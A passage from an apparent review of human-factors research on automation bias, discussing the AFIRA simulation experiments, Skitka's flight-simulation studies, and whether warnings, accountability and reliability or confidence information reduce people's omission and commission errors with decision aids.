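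To show that an effect is specific to one function, researchers have to show that it is larger for that function than for the other. A significant effect for one and a nonsignificant effect for the other are not enough, particularly when the significant one has a p-value of 0.049. Neither experiment compared the sizes of the two effects directly, which would have been awkward because they were measured in different units, clicks per minute and shares of a checklist.

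The commission errors can't settle whether distrust spread from alarms to diagnoses. By the time the false diagnosis appeared, students in both groups had experienced two missed alarms in the test, so the information group had experienced failures too. The groups might well have made equally many commission errors even if distrust did spread.

However, the same order of events supplies one striking piece of evidence for specificity. The false diagnosis came at the next fault after the second missed alarm. About 16 of the 23 students noticed that missed alarm in time, and 17 followed the false diagnosis, so at least ten must have caught AFIRA in a failure and then accepted its next diagnosis, which was wrong. This should have been rare if distrust of the alarms had spread strongly to the diagnoses.

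On balance, it is reasonable to read the two experiments as showing that the effect of experiencing a failure is specific to the function that failed. The opposite patterns in the two samples are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because chance would have to produce both. Meyer's distinction between acting on an alarm and relying on silence also predicts this result, although Bahner and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether those two responses are independent. The data support a difference in degree, and don't show that experiencing one failure has no effect on how people treat the other functions.

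### What the students learned from a missed alarm

The improvement at the first missed alarm is large and fairly robust, but its exact size is uncertain. The percentages imply eight errors among ten people in the information group and two among eleven in the experience group, so two of the 23 students are missing from the count. If both had been included and had gone against the finding, the difference would still have been significant (p ≈ 0.04). With ten people, however, an observed error rate of 80 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 44 and 97 percent. At the second missed alarm, the information group's error rate of 22.2 percent implies two errors among nine people, so one student changes the rate by eleven points.

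It is less clear why the experience group did better. Its members checked more often, opening a reading about every three seconds, compared with about every four in the information group. That difference seems too small to explain why the information group missed the fault four times as often. Bahner and colleagues also found that students who caught the first missed alarm and those who did not showed no significant difference in how many readings they had opened beforehand.

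Perhaps the students in the experience group learned what to look for. When AFIRA misses a fault, a value drifts while the screen shows no fault, and the student has to decide that the drift is real and switch on the alarm mode herself. The experience group had already faced this twice, and an experimenter had gone over their records with them. Students in the information group had never had to act without an alarm while AFIRA was running. They may have opened the right reading, seen an odd value and waited for AFIRA to confirm it.

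If that is right, "failure experience" is a misleading name for the treatment, which also included a written log of faults and feedback from an experimenter. The feedback could have improved detection by itself, because a student who hears that she overlooked a fault learns about her own monitoring as well as about the aid. Separating these effects would require another group that experienced the same missed alarms without keeping a log or receiving feedback.

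Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should expose people to failures of every function an aid performs. This follows if the effect of experiencing a failure is mostly specific to the function that failed. Such training is easy to provide for an aid like AFIRA, which has two functions, but harder for a system that has dozens. It also risks exaggerating the problem. AFIRA missed a fifth of the faults in training, and an operator who took that rate as typical of a much better aid would monitor it more than she should and have less time for her other work. Bahner and colleagues reported neither how well students did on the side tasks nor how often they rejected a correct diagnosis, so the drawbacks of the extra monitoring are unknown. It is also unknown how long the extra monitoring lasts, because the test followed the training on the same day.

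### What happened to the warning

Like Skitka's flight simulation, the Berlin experiments had no group that used the aid without a warning. To separate the effect of the warning from that of the failures, the experiments would have needed four groups: one with neither, one with only the warning, one with only the failures and one with both.

In the missed-alarm experiment, the warned students opened about 60 percent of the relevant parameters. If unwarned students would have opened 30 percent, the warning doubled the amount of checking, but if they would also have opened 60 percent, it had no effect. The published results fit both possibilities equally well, so they don't prove that warnings don't work.

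The students heard a general warning that AFIRA could fail, together with an instruction to cross-check it. A comparison with students who heard neither would have shown the combined effect, but not whether the warning or the instruction was responsible for it.

The missed-alarm experiment had no unwarned group, but it does show that the warning was not enough to make the students check the aid fully. They had practiced finding faults by hand for four hours, had been told explicitly that the aid could fail, and had been asked to verify its output. The average student still skipped two fifths of a full check, and about three in four followed the false diagnosis. Checking did not measurably decline over the first nine faults, so the students seem to have settled on a partial check early rather than gradually forgetting the warning.

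The error rate is a doubtful guide to other settings because it rests on one false diagnosis at the end of a long session. Fewer students would have accepted that diagnosis if the last fault had had more obvious symptoms. The rate was much lower in the false-diagnosis experiment, where five participants, or 21 percent, made the error. Even if all five were in the control group of twelve, the rate among people who had never met a false diagnosis would have been at most 42 percent. Reichenbach and colleagues include a third study by the same research group and give a range of 20 to 75 percent, so no single figure should be taken as the share of people who follow a faulty aid.

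The students also had little personal reason to check. In the missed-alarm experiment, each received 40 euros for completing two four-hour sessions, and a wrong repair order added some minutes at the controls. By the cost rule, a partial check may have been all that the task was worth to them. The experimenters had asked for more, so by their standard a partial check was complacency. A crew member whose own oxygen depended on the diagnosis would have had much more to lose and might have opened the remaining readings.

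## Later experiments with the same simulation

In the 2008 experiments, students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked more afterwards, but it was unclear whether the extra checking prevented commission errors. It was also unclear why some students opened every reading they needed to refute a diagnosis and then accepted the diagnosis anyway. The Berlin group studied both questions with larger samples, and researchers at Colorado State University later ran their own experiments with the simulation.

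### One false diagnosis at the start of a session

Reichenbach and colleagues trained 88 engineering students to find faults by hand and admitted to the experiment only those who passed a 45-minute test. The students then practiced briefly with a version of AFIRA that did more than the 2008 version. Once a student confirmed its diagnosis, AFIRA took all the steps needed to manage the fault and started the repair. It made no errors during this practice. The experimenters told all the students that AFIRA was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to always cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it.

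Every session ended with a false diagnosis, which came after five correct diagnoses for half of the students and after 20 for the rest. For half of each group, the session also began with a false diagnosis. The experimenters told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks, which kept them from guessing when the last fault would come.

| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Together |
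|---|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

This is the evidence on commission errors that the 2008 false-diagnosis experiment lacked. It also isolates the effect of experiencing a failure better than the 2008 missed-alarm training, which combined the failures with a written log and an experimenter's feedback. In this experiment, the early failure came unannounced during ordinary work. A student who accepted the wrong diagnosis found out because the alarm stayed red after the repair.

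The result is still fragile. The researchers' test gives a p-value below 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, gives about 0.049. One more error among the students with an early failure would have made the difference nonsignificant. Nearly all of the difference also comes from the short sessions, where students without an early failure made six errors and those with one made none. After 20 correct diagnoses, the counts were three and two, so the experiment doesn't show whether one failure still protects people after a long run of good advice.

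A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make errors more common. Among students without an early failure, six followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and three did after 20. Growing complacency would produce the opposite pattern, although a difference this small could easily be chance.

### Trust recovered while checking stayed the same

The students in the two long-session groups rated their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. Those without an early failure started with fairly high trust, which rose over the first three blocks. The false diagnosis at the end then lowered it to slightly below its starting level.

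For the other group, the early failure cut trust sharply, and trust was still lower after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten correct diagnoses but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. The second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first had.

Reichenbach and colleagues estimated that students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. The figure is approximate because the last rating before the second failure came after only about 15 correct diagnoses. It is similar to the 26 in the earlier worked example, but the 26 depended on an assumed starting estimate.

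Students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the readings needed to verify AFIRA's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 percent for students who had not. Neither figure changed significantly over the two hours. The researchers concluded that a failure affects behavior for longer than it affects trust.

That may be right, but the students without an early failure also kept checking at a steady rate while their trust rose, so checking did not change with trust in either group. Perhaps the students settled on a routine in the first block and stuck to it, as the students in the 2008 missed-alarm experiment seem to have done. If so, the timing of a failure matters a good deal, because a failure in the first minutes can shape the routine, whereas one after months of use has to break a habit. This experiment did not test such a late failure.

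The students who had an early failure opened a share of the readings only five percentage points higher than the other group's, but their error rate was more than three quarters lower. They may also have read the values more attentively, although they spent no longer on each diagnosis.

### Three routes to a commission error

The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The experimenters then asked what AFIRA had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings related to one another. They compared the answers with the log of mouse clicks and sorted the 11 commission errors by cause:

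- Six students had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened all of them, could report the contradiction and followed AFIRA anyway. He gave no clear reason.

Three of the four students in the middle group said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if AFIRA had been right. It had actually been much too low. The fourth had looked at two readings but could not recall how they related. Reichenbach and colleagues called this "looking but not seeing" and compared it to findings from other automated systems, in which people continue to look at the information but stop paying attention to it.

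Of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis, only four failed to recall everything they had checked, so the questions were not simply too hard. However, the students who rejected the diagnosis had a reason to remember, because an odd value had just changed their minds. The three who reported a normal flow may have paid no attention to the display, or they may have misread it because they expected a normal value. They may also have read it correctly, overruled it and then misremembered it, in which case they belong with the eleventh student. The experimenters asked within moments of the decision, which makes that last possibility less likely but doesn't exclude it.

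These four students fit awkwardly into Jovchevski and colleagues' division between weak and strong automation bias, because they consulted the contrary evidence but seem never to have taken it in. Reminding them to check would do little, since they would already appear to be checking.

### The same fault with and without advice

Manzey and colleagues published the results from the 88 students again in 2012, as the second of two experiments. The design, the numbers of men and women, the table of errors and the test statistics all match, so the two publications describe the same experiment. The other experiment in the 2012 paper was new and, unlike the 2008 studies, included a group that worked without any aid.

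The researchers randomly assigned 56 engineering students to four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand. A second received AFIRA's diagnoses, a third received diagnoses with a list of recommended actions, and a fourth used a version that also carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers told the aided students that AFIRA was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check its diagnoses. AFIRA then diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and got the next one wrong.

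The aid clearly helped with ordinary faults. The aided groups correctly diagnosed between 81 and 86 percent of faults by hand at the start, and almost 100 percent with AFIRA. The unaided group improved only to about 91 percent.

The false diagnosis reversed the aided students' advantage. Of the 42 aided students, 18 followed it, while 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly. This fault was easy for almost everyone without advice, which settles a doubt about whether the earlier error rates were high because the critical fault was hard to identify.

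Lost practice is an unlikely explanation, even though the aided students had not diagnosed a fault by hand for two hours. When the experimenters removed AFIRA in the next block, these students identified as large a share of faults by hand as they had at the start, and did so faster.

The researchers had expected more errors from students whose aid did more for them, but the counts were six, seven and five out of 14. With groups this small, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. The amount of automation did affect one kind of checking. Confirming the most complex faults required an intervention in the system, and students whose version of AFIRA carried out repairs tended to open the readings but skip the intervention.

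Students checked less completely when checking took more work. They completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps for faults that needed two readings, 93.1 percent for those that needed three or four, and 91.1 percent for those that also needed an intervention. A person following the cost rule would show the same pattern. Over time, the students also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, though they kept opening the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues consider this a sensible way to save effort, since the dropped readings were not needed to expose an error.

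### Why a log of clicks cannot prove that somebody checked

Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. By the verification score from the 2008 experiments, their checking was perfect. Across both experiments in the 2012 paper, 16 of the 29 commission errors came after participants had opened all the necessary readings.

To check a diagnosis, a student has to open a reading, note the number, compare it (often together with a second number) with what the diagnosis implies, and change her mind if they conflict. The log records only that she opened the reading, so an unopened reading is good evidence that she did not check, but an opened one is much weaker evidence that she did.

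The experiments also set an upper limit on how often a complete check revealed the error. In the 56-student experiment, 35 students opened everything necessary, and 24 aided students rejected the false diagnosis. Even if all 24 were among those 35, only 69 percent of the students with complete checks would have caught the error. The same calculation for the 88 students gives at most 77 of 82, or 94 percent. These percentages are upper estimates of d, the chance in the cost rule that a check reveals an error, and they come from well-trained students whose readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

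While AFIRA was right, the students who would later follow its false diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as those who would reject it. When AFIRA was wrong, the students who rejected its diagnosis spent much longer on each reading, while the others kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the students who followed the false diagnosis were no longer processing what they saw.

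Students who noticed the error may have taken longer because they had to stop and work out what was broken, so the timing doesn't show that looking longer would have helped the others. A supervisor also couldn't use it to pick out inattentive people in advance, since the two groups looked alike until AFIRA failed. Bainbridge remarked that operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and people can also click on information without taking it in.

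These findings limit the 2008 result that incomplete checking precedes commission errors. In the 56-student experiment, students who followed the false diagnosis and those who rejected it did not differ significantly in how many necessary readings they opened. The most likely reason is that these students opened about 93.5 percent of the necessary readings on average, compared with about 60 percent of the relevant ones in 2008. When nearly everyone opens nearly all the readings, the number opened can't distinguish careful people from careless ones. Both results can be true if skipping readings leads to errors and some people who skip nothing also make them.

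An employer who orders operators to open three readings at each alarm can therefore verify that they opened them, but not that they compared them with the diagnosis. Asking people what they saw reveals more, as it did with the 88 students, but it interrupts the work, and people who expect the question will probably memorize numbers for it. Planting a false diagnosis directly tests whether operators check the readings against the diagnosis, and it also lets anyone who accepts the false diagnosis experience a failure of the aid.

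### Sleep loss and early mornings

The Berlin group found that students relied less heavily on the aid when they were tired. The 32 students worked one session by day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night they opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent by day, and took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis.

AFIRA gave its only false diagnosis in each student's second session, which was at night for half of them. Seven of the 16 students who received it during the day followed it, but only one of the 16 who received it at night did. All of them had heard the same warning, so the difference came from how they acted on it. The researchers suggested that tired students knew they were prone to mistakes and guarded against them. The extra care took more effort, according to the students, and slowed their responses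 to the side task of clicking on the connection symbol.

The daytime group's results also support the link found in 2008 between incomplete checks and errors. The seven students who followed the false diagnosis had opened 61.5 percent of the readings they needed to refute it, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them.

A later experiment in the United States found the extra checking but not the benefit. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tested 49 people at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone awake overnight. They told everyone that the automation could fail and that verifying its diagnosis was important. The early group opened more readings while the system was running normally. It also took more diagnostic steps when AFIRA's advice was wrong than when it was right, but the afternoon group did not.

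Yet the two groups diagnosed the fault equally badly. Across both, the share of correct repair orders fell from 89 percent with good advice to 17 percent with wrong advice. At the next fault AFIRA gave no advice, and the share rose to 66 percent. By then the participants had practiced once more and knew that AFIRA could fail, so the improvement can't all be due to the absence of bad advice.

Limited training may explain why extra steps helped so little. These participants learned the simulation from a 30-to-40-minute slide presentation and one short practice block, while the Berlin students had hours of practice and a test of their knowledge. Somebody who doesn't know what a normal flow looks like gains little from opening the flow meter again. The two experiments also differed in how much sleep people had lost, so this one limits the Berlin finding without contradicting it.

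### Wrong advice, missing advice and missed alarms

The students in the 2008 study seemed to learn about only the function they had seen fail. Bahner and colleagues tested them on the day of the training, so the study did not show whether the effect would last.

In another experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a process-control simulation and were tested a week later. One group trained with fully reliable automation, a second with automation that misdiagnosed faults, and a third with automation that missed them. During the three-hour test, everyone encountered both a misdiagnosis and a missed fault. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow the misdiagnosis. This agrees with the narrow learning found in 2008 and is easy to understand, because these trainees had seen the aid miss faults but had never seen it give a wrong diagnosis.

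The training had also produced different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during the test. Like the 88 Berlin students, the participants adjusted their trust to recent experience. A trust rating from the end of training would have been a poor guide to who needed more practice.

In the same experiment, errors due to automation bias were much more common when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, found a related difference between wrong and missing advice. They let participants rely on a perfect aid for several trials. The aid then disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another, so both groups had the same good experience with it before the first failure. Missing advice slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but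 wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

Missing advice differs from a missed alarm because a person whose aid has disappeared can see that she has to find the fault alone. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about omission errors, but it strengthens the finding from the unaided Berlin students that a wrong answer on the screen does more harm than no answer. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids indicate when they are less confident, which would show users which diagnoses most need checking.

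### Asking people to pay attention

All of these experiments either warned every aided participant or varied something other than the instructions. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) trained people on a simulated process-control task and varied the instructions to try to make some participants more engaged and accountable than others. When the diagnostic aid failed after several routine faults, participants became significantly worse at diagnosing and managing faults. The more attentive and less attentive groups differed in comparatively few respects.

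The instructions may have been too weak to change how attentive people were. The Berlin click logs also suggest another reason why such appeals can have little effect. Most of those students were already doing nearly everything the experimenters had asked, and those who opened every reading and still missed the contradiction had no obvious way of knowing that their attention had lapsed. An instruction to compare the nitrogen flow with the value the diagnosis implies would at least have given them something specific to do with the number.

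## Experiments that change what users are told

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested instructions of this kind in the 1990s, using the simplified flight simulation in which students followed an aid they knew could be wrong. Other researchers cite their paper on the experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), mostly for its omission error rates, which were 41 percent with the aid and 3 percent without it. Every student with the aid heard the same instructions, but later experiments varied them.

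### What the flight-simulation students heard

According to Skitka's report to NASA, the experimenters told the students that the aid was fallible and the other instruments were not, and that the aid could give faulty information about an event or fail to detect one. According to Aviation Today, a trade publication, they described the aid as highly reliable but not infallible. They named these two kinds of error but otherwise kept the warning general, without saying how often or when the errors would occur.

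The statement about the gauges made the students' task much easier than that of the operator in the chemical plant. If the aid and a gauge disagreed, the gauge was right, so the students didn't have to weigh the evidence, and a check could never wrongly discredit good advice. Checking took only a glance because the gauges were on the same screen as the aid. The students still followed 65 percent of the wrong directives, and only one student followed none.

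Afterwards, they all correctly recalled from the instructions that the gauges were accurate. Three of the 40 said that the aid was 100 percent reliable, but even those three estimated that it had sometimes missed events or given wrong directives.

In a questionnaire after the flights, students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map had made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). Because they answered after flying, they may have been describing what they had done rather than what caused it.

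Skitka's report is inconsistent about whether students who thought worse of the aid made fewer errors. The table gives negative correlations between students' errors and their estimates of the share of the aid's directives that were wrong, which would mean that the more sceptical students did better. But the accompanying text says that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, so either the table's labels or the text must be wrong.

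### Orders, explanations and prompts

The next experiment varied the instructions. Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, published the results in a journal, and the NASA report gives the details. The 144 students flew the same simulation, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs, with six opportunities for each kind of error. Everyone heard that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The experimenters then gave one of three instructions:

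- Some students heard that they could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and map.
- Others heard that they must verify every directive.
- The rest heard that they must verify every directive, and also that people tend to rely too much on such aids. The experimenters explained omission and commission errors to them and told them how to prevent both.

For half of the students in each group, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every directive.

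| What the experimenters added | Omission errors | Commission errors, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| An order to verify | No effect detected | 3.31, against 3.84 without the order |
| An order to verify and an explanation of automation bias | No effect detected | 2.59, against 3.84 without either |
| The word "Verify" with each directive | No effect detected | No effect detected |
| A second crew member | No effect detected | No effect detected |

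The students who were told only that they could verify directives followed 64 percent of the wrong ones, almost exactly the rate in the 1999 experiment. The explanation and the order together reduced this to 43 percent. That is a useful reduction, but the students in this group still made commission errors a few minutes after being told exactly what a commission error was.

Skitka concluded that the explanation worked and that the order alone did not, but the published figures support only part of this. The paper reports an F statistic of 12.80 for the effect of the instructions on commission errors, where F compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them. The published averages and standard deviations imply an F of only about 3.8, assuming equal groups of 32 solo performers or pairs, which is still statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03). The order and explanation together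 led to 1.25 fewer errors than the mildest instruction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.2. They led to only 0.72 fewer errors than the order alone, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12). The order alone may also have helped a little. The experiment was too small to show how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

The same caution applies to the prompt and the second crew member. Each side of these comparisons had 48 solo performers or pairs, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect smaller than about three quarters of an error. However, the prompt had an obvious weakness because it appeared with both correct and incorrect directives. It could not show students which ones to doubt, and those who ignored it were usually no worse off.

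One student in each pair steered and pressed all the buttons. The other was supposed to help with monitoring but also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka had considered two opposite predictions, that a second person would catch more errors and that people would make less effort once they shared responsibility. The result fits neither prediction well, though the two effects may have cancelled each other out.

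None of the instructions reduced omission errors, even though students in the explanation group were advised to monitor the instruments when the aid was silent. They had to follow that advice continuously, with nothing on the screen to prompt them, whereas an order to verify directives applied only when a directive appeared.

### The same training with professional pilots

Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues repeated the test with professional aircrews in a more realistic flight simulator (*Aircrews and Automation Bias*, 2001). They found that neither training about automation bias nor prompts to verify had any effect. The pilots may already have known what the training told them, or had habits that a short briefing could not change. Since the students had improved only modestly, the aircrew result makes it doubtful that a briefing about automation bias would help people who use an aid for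 a living.

Pilots who knew what to check did not always check it. In another set of simulated flights, with single pilots, the engine-warning display falsely indicated a fire. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all the pilots still shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

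So the pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it. In terms of Lee and See's account of trust, the instruction had affected their beliefs but not their behavior. A better explanation of the rule would have told them little they didn't already know.

### Telling people that they will have to answer for their decisions

An experimenter can also tell the user that she will have to justify her performance. This gives her no information about the aid, but by the cost rule it raises L, the loss from an uncaught error, because she now bears more of that loss.

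Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tried to make pilots of highly automated aircraft feel accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. When they looked back through the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experimenters had tried to make them feel that way, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more inclined to say that they feel accountable.

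In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were told they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The type of accountability matters because a user who is accountable for something else, such as speed, has a reason to check less.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters had made accountable. Accountability seems to have helped more when the aid was less reliable.

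The difference between students and pilots plausibly arises because being told they will have to explain themselves changes the situation more for students. Students taking part for course credit otherwise have little at stake, while professional pilots in a simulator already feel observed by people who know the job.

### Stating how reliable the aid is

A specific warning lets the user calculate how much to trust an aid. Skitka's NASA report includes three experiments in which students read descriptions, without a simulator, and were told the reliability of both the aid and the gauges before every decision. In one experiment, 70 students imagined flying a damaged twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, as the stated reliability of the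 computer and the gauges changed from one decision to the next, starting from 50 percent.

Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. When the computer and the gauges were equally reliable, the students showed no significant preference for the computer on average. Some leaned toward the computer throughout and others toward the gauges, but these tendencies cancelled out.

Skitka took this to mean that people who make commission errors in the simulator fail to look at the gauges, since people who have both readings in front of them do not discount the gauges. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this failure to look weak automation bias. Skitka found the conclusion encouraging because it should be easier to get people to look at the gauges than to change how they weigh the readings.

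But if failing to look were the whole problem, ordering students to verify every directive should have helped more than it did. They may have disobeyed the order, or glanced at the gauges without taking them in, as some of the Berlin students did. The written descriptions removed both possibilities, but they also removed the steering task and the time pressure. They therefore show that people can use what they are told about an aid's reliability when they have nothing else to do.

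In the other two experiments, one source reported a problem and the other reported none. Sixty-nine students decided whether to stop a car that might have lost its oil pressure, and 61 decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. The students again showed no overall preference for the computer, but they preferred to act. They shut down the reactor in about 68 percent of decisions when the computer reported the problem, and in about 69 percent when the gauges did.

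Skitka calls this an "action bias" because students often acted on the less reliable source, but that is too harsh on them. Suppose the computer is 80 percent reliable and indicates overheating, while the gauges are 90 percent reliable and show normal running. If the two states were equally likely beforehand and the two sources err independently, the chance that the reactor is overheating is still 31 percent. It is sensible for a supervisor to shut down a reactor when there is a 31 percent chance of releasing radioactivity. If the prior chance of overheating was one in a thousand, the chance is only about 1 in 2,250, and the case for a shutdown is much weaker. The students did not learn how common overheating was, so there was no single correct answer.

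The students were also more inclined to act when failing to act was dangerous and when acting was safe. For example, they stopped the car more readily in a safe neighborhood than in a dangerous one. Users who know an aid's error rate still have to consider the consequences of each mistake, as these students seem to have done.

### Stated rates in actual use

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested the effect of telling people how reliable an aid is. Twenty-four participants used the aid while deciding whether simulated soldiers were friendly or hostile. The aid could identify a soldier as friendly only if the soldier carried a working transponder. Otherwise its response was "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend with a faulty transponder. The aid's reliability varied during the experiment, and the researchers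 told half of the participants what it was.

Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to treat a target as hostile more appropriately as the reliability changed. In this task, they could use the stated rate to interpret the aid's answer. An "unknown" calls for a different response if nine in ten soldiers labeled that way are enemies than if six in ten are, and nobody can tell from a single answer which rate applies.

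In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) had participants perform two tasks at once with an aid that was 75 percent reliable. The researchers told some participants that it was 90 percent reliable, some that it was 75 percent and others that it was 60 percent. One experiment ran over two days and another over four.

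At first, people expected the aid to be as reliable as they had been told. Those told 90 percent corrected their estimate after the first day, but those told 60 percent still underrated the aid at the end, after four days. The groups differed little in how much they used it.

The people who underrated the aid used it about as much as everyone else, so they had the chance to discover that it was better than they thought. Avoidance therefore doesn't explain why its bad reputation lasted. They may have noticed its errors more readily because they expected them. Skitka's flight-simulation students also underrated their aid and followed it anyway.

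The two experiments can be reconciled. Wang and colleagues gave true figures for a reliability that changed, which participants would have struggled to work out themselves. Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave figures for a constant reliability, and over several days participants could rely on their own experience instead. A stated rate seems to matter most when users can't easily learn the aid's reliability from experience, such as when errors are rare or users seldom find out whether the aid was right.

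People may also respond differently to an error rate they are told than to one they experience. Decision researchers have found that people tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read its probability, and too little when they learn from experience how often it happens. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, applied this idea to software that warns of phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to steal passwords. If the pattern holds for decision aids, a manual that mentions a 1 percent error rate could make new users too cautious, and a few months of good advice could then make them too relaxed.

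### Telling people when the aid is likely to be wrong

An operator can't use an overall error rate, however accurate, to decide which diagnoses to check, because the rate is the same for every diagnosis. In the earlier worked example, a check is worth making when the chance of an error is above 3.75 percent. An operator who knows only that her aid is wrong 10 percent of the time should therefore check every diagnosis. If she also learns that the aid is wrong 2 percent of the time on leaks and 18 percent on valves, and that the two are equally common, she should check only the valve diagnoses.

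| Policy, over 100 diagnoses | Cost of checks | Loss from uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Check everything | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Check only valve diagnoses | 150 | 280 | 430 |

She lets through slightly more errors than if she checked everything, but she makes half as many checks. The advantage would grow if the aid's errors were more concentrated or if she had more work competing for her attention.

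In *The Impact of Context-Related Reliability on Automation Failure Detection and Scanning Behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tested information of this sort in the multi-task flight simulation they used for their model of optimal monitoring. They told participants that the automation's reliability depended on context. These participants detected the automation's failures better, and their other tasks did not suffer. Missing a failure is an omission error, so the information reduced omissions here, unlike the explanation that Skitka's students heard.

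In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave some of their 225 participants short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. Each participant worked on one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them recognize the AI's failures and by leading them to follow the AI more often on cases where it was more accurate than they were.

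It matters that people followed the aid more often, because a general warning is unlikely to have that effect. A description of the aid's weak spots can reduce both misuse and disuse by making the chemical-plant operator more doubtful of its valve diagnoses and more willing to accept a diagnosis of a leak.

Telling users which kinds of cases an aid handles poorly works only if someone has identified those kinds and users can recognize them. An aid can spare users from having to recognize them by estimating its own chance of being right on each case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with a system that helps pilots respond to icing. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for different responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make the situation worse.

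In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the decision aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continuously updated information about its confidence in its current diagnosis. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

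These were experienced pilots, like the aircrews who did not benefit from training about automation bias. The contrast suggests that professionals can use information about an aid if it bears on the decision they are making, and that the earlier training failed more because of its content than its recipients. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments used different aids and measured different outcomes.

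Confidence displays can also mislead users, who may reject a correct diagnosis because it is shown with low confidence or accept a wrong one without checking because the confidence is high. The display therefore helps only if the aid is right more often when the displayed confidence is higher. In unusual situations, both the diagnosis and the confidence figure may be wrong, so the figure is least reliable when the user needs it most.

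Feedback about people's trust has been less successful than information about the case. People who learn that they trust an aid too much still don't know which advice to reject. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback meant to match people's trust to what an aid could do. The feedback did not make them more accurate in deciding when to use the aid, and it did not add to the benefit of greater transparency, which means showing users more of what lies behind the advice.

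### Can instructions prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams. Taken literally, this has held up well, since no instruction in any of these experiments eliminated the errors. In Skitka's experiments, students who had been taught about automation bias still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives.

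Readers can easily mistake the sentence for the much stronger claim that instructions have no effect. But students who were both ordered to verify and given an explanation made about a third fewer commission errors. That reduction would matter to an employer deciding whether to spend ten minutes on such a briefing, even though the problem remains serious. The aircrew results support the stronger claim better, but they come from one kind of work and one short training.

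The evidence on general warnings is weaker than the review's wording suggests. People who are told that an aid may be wrong still make many errors, so the warning does not eliminate them. Skitka's experiments could not show whether it reduces them, because everyone who used the aid was warned. The strongest reason for pessimism is that neither of two more forceful interventions, an order to verify and a prompt with every directive, had a detectable effect on its own.

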